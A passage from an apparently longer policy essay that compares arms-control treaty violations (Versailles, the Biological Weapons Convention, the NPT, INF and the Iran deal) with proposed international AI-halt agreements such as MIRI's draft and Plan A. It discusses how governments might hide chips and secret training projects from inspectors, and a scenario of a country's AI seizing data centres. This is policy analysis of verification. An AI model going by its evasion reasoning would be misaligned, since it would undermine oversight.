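| Treaty of Versailles, 1919: a German air force, tanks, submarines and an army above 100,000 men | Within about two years | About five years | A British newspaper and a German politician, in 1926 |
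| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972: all biological weapons | Before the treaty took effect in 1975 | About 15 years | A senior scientist who defected in 1989 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which Iraq joined in 1969: Iraqi nuclear weapons | Early 1980s | About ten years | Inspections after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War |
| NPT, which North Korea joined in 1985: North Korean nuclear weapons | By about 1990 | About two years | Analysis of samples taken by the first inspectors, in 1992 |
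| US–North Korean freeze on plutonium production, 1994, alongside the NPT | Late 1990s, with uranium instead | About four years | US intelligence, in 2002 |
| US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1987: ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Probably mid-2000s | Up to about eight years | US intelligence, which led to a public accusation in 2014 |

Germany cheated on the Treaty of Versailles despite the foreign inspectors in the country. Its army trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, out of the inspectors' reach. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported on the secret co-operation, and the former chancellor Philipp Scheidemann denounced it in parliament. The Allies withdrew their inspectors the next month anyway. Adolf Hitler, who took power in 1933, announced an air force and conscription in 1935. By then the Allies' unwillingness to act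 had long been the main obstacle to enforcement.

The Soviet Union faced no inspectors, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no system for verifying compliance. It expanded its programme after signing and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. An accidental release of anthrax killed at least 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and made the United States suspicious, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The programme's scale became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

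This history should lower confidence in whistleblowers. If one in a thousand insiders leaked each year, the invented rate used earlier, a secret shared by 30,000 people would leak about 30 times a year. For such a secret to last 15 years on average, the rate would have to be about one in 450,000 a year. Most of the staff knew only part of the programme, so there were fewer real insiders, but the police state had clearly made talking difficult and dangerous.

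Inspectors in Iraq visited the nuclear facilities that the government had declared, while much of the weapons work went on elsewhere. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) says that Iraq nearly succeeded in building a weapon despite the inspections. North Korea kept inspectors out for more than six years after joining the treaty. When they arrived, they soon found evidence that the country had produced more plutonium than it had admitted. The discovery did not stop North Korea from leaving the treaty in 2003 and testing a bomb in 2006.

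The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty began with some of the most intrusive inspections in the history of arms control, but its terms ended the inspections in 2001. US intelligence later concluded that Russia had probably started developing a banned missile by the middle of that decade. The United States publicly accused Russia of the violation in 2014, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019.

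### Agreements that held

Some arms-control agreements have lasted. Baker finds no clear violations of the treaties that limit nuclear testing, the first of which dates from 1963. The United States and Russia mostly complied with their limits on nuclear missiles and warheads. Almost every state without nuclear weapons in 1968 joined the NPT and has not built them. Of the four later nuclear powers, three never joined and North Korea left. Inspectors missed several secret programmes under the early inspection system, but every programme that Baker reviewed was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon.

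The treaties with the best compliance records cover things that outsiders can detect from far away. A network of about 300 stations monitors for nuclear explosions, and states can count missile silos by satellite. But a biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. For now, a frontier training run is more like a missile silo than a biological weapons laboratory, but as runs get smaller, monitoring a halt would become more like monitoring biological weapons.

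Nuclear monitoring also improved with experience. Baker notes that all strongest inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones, and Iraq's programme shocked governments into giving international inspectors much wider powers. This is good evidence that a halt could become harder to evade as it aged. But the nuclear reforms followed a near miss, whereas the first serious violation of an AI halt might succeed.

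### Breakout time under the Iran nuclear deal

Nuclear analysts use "breakout time" to mean how long a country would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. Such a breakout can be open, and it does not include the time needed to build the weapon. The measure appeals to designers of AI agreements, some of whom want to adapt it. In simplified form:

breakout time ≈ enrichment work still needed ÷ work the centrifuges can do in a year

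The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers limited both how fast Iran could enrich uranium and how much enriched uranium it could keep. Producing enough material for one bomb from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 units of enrichment work. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, each of which does a little less than one unit a year, so starting from natural uranium would have taken slightly more than a year. Starting from partly enriched uranium is faster because much of the work is already done, so the deal also capped the stockpile at 300 kg and its enrichment at 3.67%. US officials estimated that these limits raised the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

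| Restriction or inspection right | Planned duration |
|---|---|
| Number of working centrifuges | 10 years |
| Size and enrichment level of the stockpile | 15 years |
| Monitoring of centrifuge production | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium mines and mills | 25 years |

The expiry dates were a compromise. Iran would not accept permanent special restrictions when other NPT members had none, and its opponents hoped that relations would improve in the meantime. President Barack Obama acknowledged in April 2015 that breakout time could shrink almost to zero by years 13 to 15, as Iran introduced better centrifuges. Gan's response window shrinks for a similar reason.

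The agreement did not last long enough to test the effect of those dates. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was within the main limits. About a year later, Iran began exceeding those limits in announced steps. It began enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. By 2024, American officials estimated breakout time at one or two weeks.

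Once uranium is enriched to 60%, only about 1% of the work needed to reach weapons grade remains. Murphy (2026), in *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, reports that Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg enriched to up to that level in June 2025, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still had access to all of Iran's declared nuclear sites. They had seen the time available for a response run out, but could only report it. The IAEA also said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme.

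Israel and the United States then bombed the sites, destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be operating. But the attack also left outsiders knowing much less. A year later the IAEA had no information about the enriched stockpile and could not inspect the bombed facilities, according to the Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). In November 2026 the agency still did not know the exact location of an underground enrichment site at Isfahan or whether the site held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

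A second war began in February 2026. When Iran and the United States signed a preliminary settlement in June, the head of the IAEA said any Iranian pledge not to build a weapon would need "very strong" verification (Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026)). A brief from the Quincy Institute concludes that the 2015 deal has effectively ended and the restored United Nations sanctions have begun a period of greater economic and political pressure.

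For a halt, the sequence after 2018 is at least as worrying as secret cheating. One party openly withdrew, which removed the other's reason to comply, and the attempt to impose the limits by force left inspectors unable to monitor compliance. Bombing a suspected data centre could have the same result if the host government responded by expelling inspectors from all its other data centres.

### Age, politics and weak inspection

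Governments have broken arms treaties both soon after joining and many years later. Germany and the Soviet Union cheated almost at once, North Korea within about five years of joining the NPT, Iraq after more than a decade, and Russia after nearly two decades. These are a handful of famous cases, all of them exposed, so they cannot be used to estimate a yearly rate of cheating. They suggest, however, that the first years of a halt would need full monitoring, because a government may sign with no intention of complying.

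Weak inspection is a more consistent feature of these cases. The Soviet Union faced no inspections, Iraq's inspectors saw only what it declared, North Korea delayed its inspections, and inspections under the missile treaty had lapsed. Interwar Germany is the exception, because it had inspectors but no opponent determined to act on their findings. Plans to cheat may partly explain why inspections were weak, since a government that intends to cheat will resist strong inspections when it negotiates.

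Changes of government had large effects in both directions. Hitler turned limited violations into open rearmament, and Trump abandoned a deal that his predecessor had negotiated. But Yeltsin admitted to the Soviet programme, and South Africa's last apartheid government dismantled its nuclear weapons before joining the NPT in 1991. A longer agreement has to survive more leaders. To illustrate, if each US presidential election carried a 10% chance of bringing in a president who would leave a halt, the chance of an American exit would be 10% after one election and 41% after five. A pause from 2035 to 2040, as in Plan A, would span at least the 2036 election.

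Some norms have grown stronger with age. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are nine today. Between 1999 and 2025, North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear test, even though the treaty banning all tests had never come into force. The effect of norms is hard to separate from that of other causes of restraint, including American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons programme. Compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also makes the norm look stronger than it is, because some of the states that most wanted a bomb never joined.

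Old norms can fail when governments feel threatened. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, about half a century after joining the 1925 protocol that banned their use, and faced little punishment. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia. But they left openly, under rules that require six months' notice. In Gan's model, a secret programme would need slightly less than six months to catch up two years into a pause, so an open exit with that much notice would still leave rivals time to respond.

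## How proposed AI agreements plan for a long halt

Designers of AI agreements know that treaties can decay, and they have tried to plan for it. Their drafts and scenarios are expert judgement, which is weaker evidence than measurements or historical records, partly because the people who design a plan usually also judge how well it would work. Some have tested their ideas, but only lightly. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project describes about 100 exercises in which players acted as governments, companies and AIs. Only about ten began with a US–China agreement in prospect, and in those the organisers told the players that both countries wanted one. Such exercises can expose gaps in a plan, but they can't show how often real governments would cheat. Designers are most believable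 when they admit weaknesses in their own proposals, as they often do about the effects of time.

### MIRI's draft has no end date

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft agreement. The halt would last until developers could safely build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task), which might take decades. Governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had a several-year record of solving problems in alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), experts agreed that the methods worked, and strong controls on misuse were in place. The team thinks a five-year pause might substantially reduce the danger but might not be long enough.

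Chips would keep running existing models. A coalition led by the United States and China would find existing chips, track new ones, and register and monitor every cluster above the draft's 16-chip limit. Inspectors would need constant physical access until engineers had built tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because each side would assume the other was hiding something.

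Scher and colleagues worry that better methods would make fixed limits too loose. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the limits must fall just as fast to give the same protection. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would shrink to a single H100 in about two and a half years. In a little over four years, the ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to 10^22 FLOP, the level below which the draft now requires no monitoring. If the compute needed fell 1.35-fold a year instead, the same changes would take about nine and 15 years. Eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try.

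The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. Medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They worry more about sudden discoveries than steady progress, because steady progress at least gives warning that the agreement is becoming unstable. They cite an estimate that the Transformer reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress in one step.

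Under MIRI's proposed agreement, the technical body could immediately change the training limit, the cluster limit or the list of restricted research if waiting would be dangerous. The change would stay in force for 30 days unless the governing council objected.

Scher and colleagues expect cheating from two main sources: secret projects backed by member states, and countries that never joined. Under their proposed agreement, inspectors could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours. Members could respond to a confirmed project first with sanctions, then with cyberattacks, and finally by seizing or disabling its hardware. A country that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters, and the others could still act against it afterwards. Compliant countries would get access to the coalition's supervised computing for safe uses, which MIRI hopes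 would make joining worth more than staying out.

MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat countries that break such norms. Neither is very reassuring, since North Korea built its bomb despite sanctions, and the bombing of Iran's sites left inspectors unable to find its uranium. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a long halt could end with leaders having to weigh the risk that a secret project is about to succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

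### Plan A sets a timetable

The AI Futures Project expects any agreement to break down eventually, so it designed Plan A to work out how to build superintelligence safely before that happens. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who also contributed some of Plan A's text, summarises the timetable. In the scenario, the United States and China know where nearly all AI chips are by about 2030 and can inspect each other's data centres. They then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability until the mid-2030s, when they pause at roughly the level of top human experts. They use these AIs for the safety work, which takes until about 2040. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the pause could continue if that work was unfinished.

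Alexander gives three main reasons not to take much longer, all of which imply that Plan A would get harder to enforce over time. The agreement could collapse, as the Iran deal did. A secret project could succeed if it had enough years. And dangerous training might become possible on a university's computers, at which point neither country could be sure the other was complying.

Chip production would continue throughout. A system of tradable permits for computing power would limit economic growth to one doubling a year, which Kokotajlo regards as a slowdown. Inspectors would miss some chips. *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could hide 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This range is an 80% interval and assumes competent American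 enforcement. The group acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that much uncertainty remains.

One branch of the scenario follows a secret Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers had moved to China by the end of 2025. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and roughly half are used for AI research. The secret project needs more than ten years to do what the leading companies could have done in about one, which readers of Plan A found surprisingly slow. The formula for research speed used earlier gives a similar answer. With equal labour and one two-hundredth of the research chips, a project would work at about 9% of the normal speed and take roughly 11 years to make one year's progress.

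That result depends on keeping better methods from whoever is cheating. Plan A would therefore slow algorithmic research and let legal projects progress mainly by adding chips that a secret project could not get. Inspectors could also raise the legal ceiling just fast enough to stay ahead of any secret rival. The ceiling would stop rising during the pause, but a secret project running at 9% of normal speed would make only about half a year of progress in five years. Kokotajlo thinks the hidden chips would pose little threat over a couple of years but could do "all sorts of things" over decades.

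The AI Futures Project also expects secret projects to become less likely with time. By 2040 in the scenario, governments are very confident that none exists, because they have reliable lie detectors and can check what a data centre is doing without seeing its secrets. The group thinks inspectors would probably find a project of this size even without such tools, but is less sure. Some of these tools don't yet work. Plan A would have expert-level AIs to help develop them and a halt at today's level would not, so the forecast is better evidence about Plan A than about such a halt.

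Kokotajlo's greatest fear, ahead of cheating, is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a related objection, that Plan A explains in detail how each country could watch the other and destroy its chips but has no procedure for settling disputes. A long agreement would produce many disputes, most of them too small to justify destroying anything.

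### Limits based on AI breakout time

A proposal from September 2026 adapts the idea of breakout time from the Iran deal. For AI, this would be the time a skilled, well-funded team needs to get from the best permitted models to dangerous ones, meaning AI that could improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons. The proposal has no end date and aims for a breakout time of at least two to three years. Estimates would be very uncertain, but slow institutions could still react if a supposed three years turned out to be one, whereas they might not if a supposed one year turned out to be four months.

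Regulators could lengthen the breakout time by permitting weaker models or fewer chips. In the proposal's example, allowing GPT-6 under a given cap on chips might be as safe as allowing only the older Fable 5.0 under a cap twice as high. The proposal predicts that some forbidden research will continue and that its results will leak. If somebody published a better training method, regulators could order companies to delete their strongest models. If somebody released a powerful model for anyone to download, regulators could cut the number of chips each organisation could hold.

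This proposal deals with the shrinking response window more directly than MIRI's draft or Plan A does. In Gan's game, deterring a cheat who needs 24 months takes about 0.016 findings a month, half the level needed at the start of the baseline pause. That requirement would not rise as long as regulators kept the breakout time at 24 months. The comparison is inexact because Gan's cheat needs only to overtake a rival, while the proposal counts the time to reach a dangerous capability.

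Keeping the breakout time constant would be very difficult. The proposal's author thinks AI is only one or two years from improving itself unaided, so halting at the September 2026 frontier would have been too late to leave a two-year margin. The author would therefore delete at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. A cheat could still start from the best downloadable models, which were then six to eight months behind the frontier. Deletion could also make cheating more rewarding. Copies of a deleted model are small and easy to hide, and a government that secretly kept one would start ahead of everyone who had complied.

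Breakout time is also much harder to calculate for AI than for uranium, because each advance in AI can speed up the next and the last stage may be the fastest. This proposal would tighten its limits whenever methods improved, whereas the Iran deal relaxed its limits on a schedule. Every reduction would test governments' commitment again, because it would take away a tool that people were already using.

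### Keep the chips or dismantle them

MIRI's draft and Plan A both leave a large stock of chips in use under inspection. After the AI Futures Project released Plan A, one commenter asked why governments with that much political will would not dismantle the chip industry instead. The commenter suggested that they could destroy many existing chips, as well as the chip factories and their machines, and disperse the teams that know how to build more. The commenter estimated that if the agreement later collapsed, rebuilding the industry and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to negotiate another agreement.

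One argument is that governments regulate physical objects better than ideas. The commenter imagines an Indian company publishing a harmless-looking paper about making its AI smoother to use. Academics notice that the model also seems cleverer, but by the time an understaffed American agency understands what has happened, companies elsewhere have copied the technique. No single step looks serious enough for a diplomatic crisis. The commenter doubts that regulating ideas could slow progress by more than a factor of two, and expects the firms and countries most willing to skirt the rules to gain an advantage.

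The commenter also argues that Plan A leaves more for a cheat to exploit. A country that secretly built a smarter AI could take over a few percent of the world's huge legal data centres and connect the AI to an economy already full of robots and drones. In a world without advanced chips or robots, the country would first have to build them, and others would probably notice.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* applies the overhang argument to Plan A and concludes that if the agreement failed, the extra chips would make a race to superintelligence much faster than if there had been no agreement. The paper adds that because Plan A would publish new methods and then ban the most dangerous ones, a defector could gain a large advantage almost instantly by using every banned method. The number of companies and countries able to do this would grow during the 2030s. A faster race adds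 little risk if an ordinary race is already 99% likely to end in extinction, but it could add a great deal if that risk is 10%.

Kokotajlo accepts that a project that was a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033, because it would have many more chips. Plan A would address this by letting the United States and China destroy each other's new data centres if the deal breaks down. Chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country, or each side could build its new data centres in countries where the other could seize them without attacking its homeland.

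Tom Davidson, who developed the "dry tinder" criticism, doubts that this threat would deter as well as nuclear retaliation. A country that destroyed its rival's chips would expect to lose its own, so it might prefer to tolerate the violation. Kokotajlo replies that carrying out the threat should do serious harm to both sides, so that governments would do it only to prevent something worse than losing their chips. But he also expects more of the economy to depend on AI every year. Punishing a violation would then harm the punisher more each year, and a cheat might reasonably conclude that nobody would do it. Deterrence also collapses in Gan's model when the honest country would rather wait than act.

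The AI Futures Project's main reply to the case for dismantling chips is that a project might already have hidden some. In Plan A, 100,000 secret chips would be too few to matter, because legal projects would have thousands of times as many and could keep advancing. After a shutdown, those secret chips might be the most powerful AI cluster in the world. The group imagines such a project in 2040, with training methods 10 to 100 times better than in 2030 and only a few years from automating AI research, while governments are still negotiating over how to restart. The group doesn't think it is obvious which plan would be safer.

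Wear would weaken such a project less than the commenter hopes. The commenter believes most chips fail after about five years. If 9% failed each year, the higher of the rates discussed earlier, about 39,000 of the 100,000 would still work after ten years. With methods 10 to 100 times better, they could do as much training as 390,000 to 3.9 million chips could at the start. Dismantling the industry is therefore safest if inspectors find nearly all the hidden chips early or if governments can also slow research. It protects much better against an open breakdown, when everyone would need years to rebuild, than against hidden chips.

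One commenter thinks that governments frightened enough to destroy their own chip factories would not dare to cheat. Another participant replied that fear mostly affects where countries set the limit. Two frightened governments would agree to a lower limit, but each could still gain by secretly exceeding it.

Some proposals compromise between the two positions. Davidson would stop building data centres but allow more progress in software, so that a broken agreement would not leave a large stock of unused computing power. Kokotajlo calls this very reasonable but prefers Plan A, partly because governments can destroy chips but can't make people forget an algorithm. Spare chips could also run safer methods that need ten times as much computing. Scher and colleagues recognise that keeping chips could leave others little time to stop a breakout, while a country without chips or a supply chain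 might need a decade or more to break out. Their proposal still keeps the chips, to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and relies on strong verification and the will to enforce it.

### Would lasting enforcement need a surveillance state?

Critics of a halt fear that enforcement would become oppressive as inspectors had to search more places and watch more people. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that several people called even Plan A's rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon".

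Alexander replies that the rules resemble ordinary industrial regulation. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. American makers and sellers of controlled medicines such as Xanax already follow similar rules, which cause paperwork and sometimes shortages, but most people barely notice them. Alexander guesses that chipmaking, which is now about as regulated as the average American industry, would become more heavily regulated than 95% of American industries, and that chips would cost perhaps a few percent more. The US government introduced some comparable rules in January 2026, including identity checks on chip buyers, and hardly anyone objected.

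Home computers would be exempt at first. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could organise secretly. If production of consumer devices seemed likely to double, governments might tax the devices or require designs that can't train AI. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s even without an AI boom.

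Better methods could make the problem arrive sooner. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, the required share of the world's devices would drop from 5–10% to 0.2–0.4% in three years. That would still be millions of machines, but the margin would be shrinking quickly. Alexander concedes the general point in Astral Codex Ten's introduction to Plan A, writing that stopping this trend completely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions". Plan A's timetable is meant to end before governments have to decide whether to use them.

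His reply is most persuasive for limits of about 10,000 chips, where inspectors would deal almost entirely with large organisations. It is still reasonable at 1,000 chips. At 100, inspectors would have to cover 10 to 30 times as many known sites as at 10,000, including some in universities and hospitals. MIRI's limit of 16 chips would cover even more sites, but a cluster that size is far too expensive for ordinary households. The surveillance objection is strongest when one chip, or a few home computers, would be enough for forbidden training.

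Research restrictions are harder to defend as ordinary regulation because they apply to people and ideas. MIRI's draft would make it illegal to fund, teach or publish banned research anywhere, and researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. Inspectors would interview scientists and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues point out that governments already restrict nuclear research, and suggest narrow powers, international control and openness as safeguards. They argue that without a halt, superintelligence could leave between one and ten people with unprecedented power. That argument is serious if superintelligence is close, but weak for readers who think it is far away. Plan A would also restrict freedom by stopping companies from releasing new downloadable models after 2030.

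Those enforcing a halt might therefore have to choose between monitoring researchers closely from the start and monitoring computers much more widely later. The case for either is weaker the more slowly algorithms would improve without restrictions.

### Tools for offsetting a growing temptation

The proposals combine several tools, and each becomes less effective under different conditions.

| Tool | Where it appears | How it reduces temptation | What could weaken it over time |
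|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Plan A, which aims to finish by about 2040 | A slow secret project runs out of time | Safety research may be unfinished, and an extension gives the cheat more time |
| Falling thresholds | MIRI's emergency changes; the breakout-time proposal | A cheat still needs a long time to reach dangerous AI, even as methods improve | Each reduction brings more people under the rules or takes away tools they use |
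| Chip caps | Davidson's alternative; the breakout-time proposal; dismantling, in its extreme form | A cheat has less computing power, and a broken agreement leads to a slower race | Better methods make every hidden chip more useful |
| Shared benefits | MIRI's supervised computing; Plan A's data centres and income for other countries | Compliant countries have more to lose | A government seeking superiority gains little from benefits that its rivals also receive |
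| Faster response | MIRI's 24-hour inspections; Plan A's public research logs and power to destroy chips | Others can act before a breakout succeeds | Hidden sites publish no logs, and destroying chips costs more as economies depend on them |

Falling thresholds are the most direct answer to better methods, but they require governments to keep tightening the rules for years without an obvious emergency. A fixed term requires less persistence and suits a threat like the secret project in Plan A, which takes more than a decade, but it would do little against a project that could succeed in two years. Kokotajlo points out that anyone who thinks a small secret project could succeed that fast should also expect the largest companies to reach superintelligence within months if there were no agreement. Faster progress would therefore make a halt both harder to enforce and more urgent.

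Some of these tools work against each other. Countries can share the benefits of AI more generously if they have more chips, but those chips would also make a broken agreement more dangerous. Public research logs would expose a violation at a declared site almost immediately, while monthly audits might leave a company weeks to work unobserved. But the staff of a hidden project would also learn from those logs every method discovered by researchers working legally.
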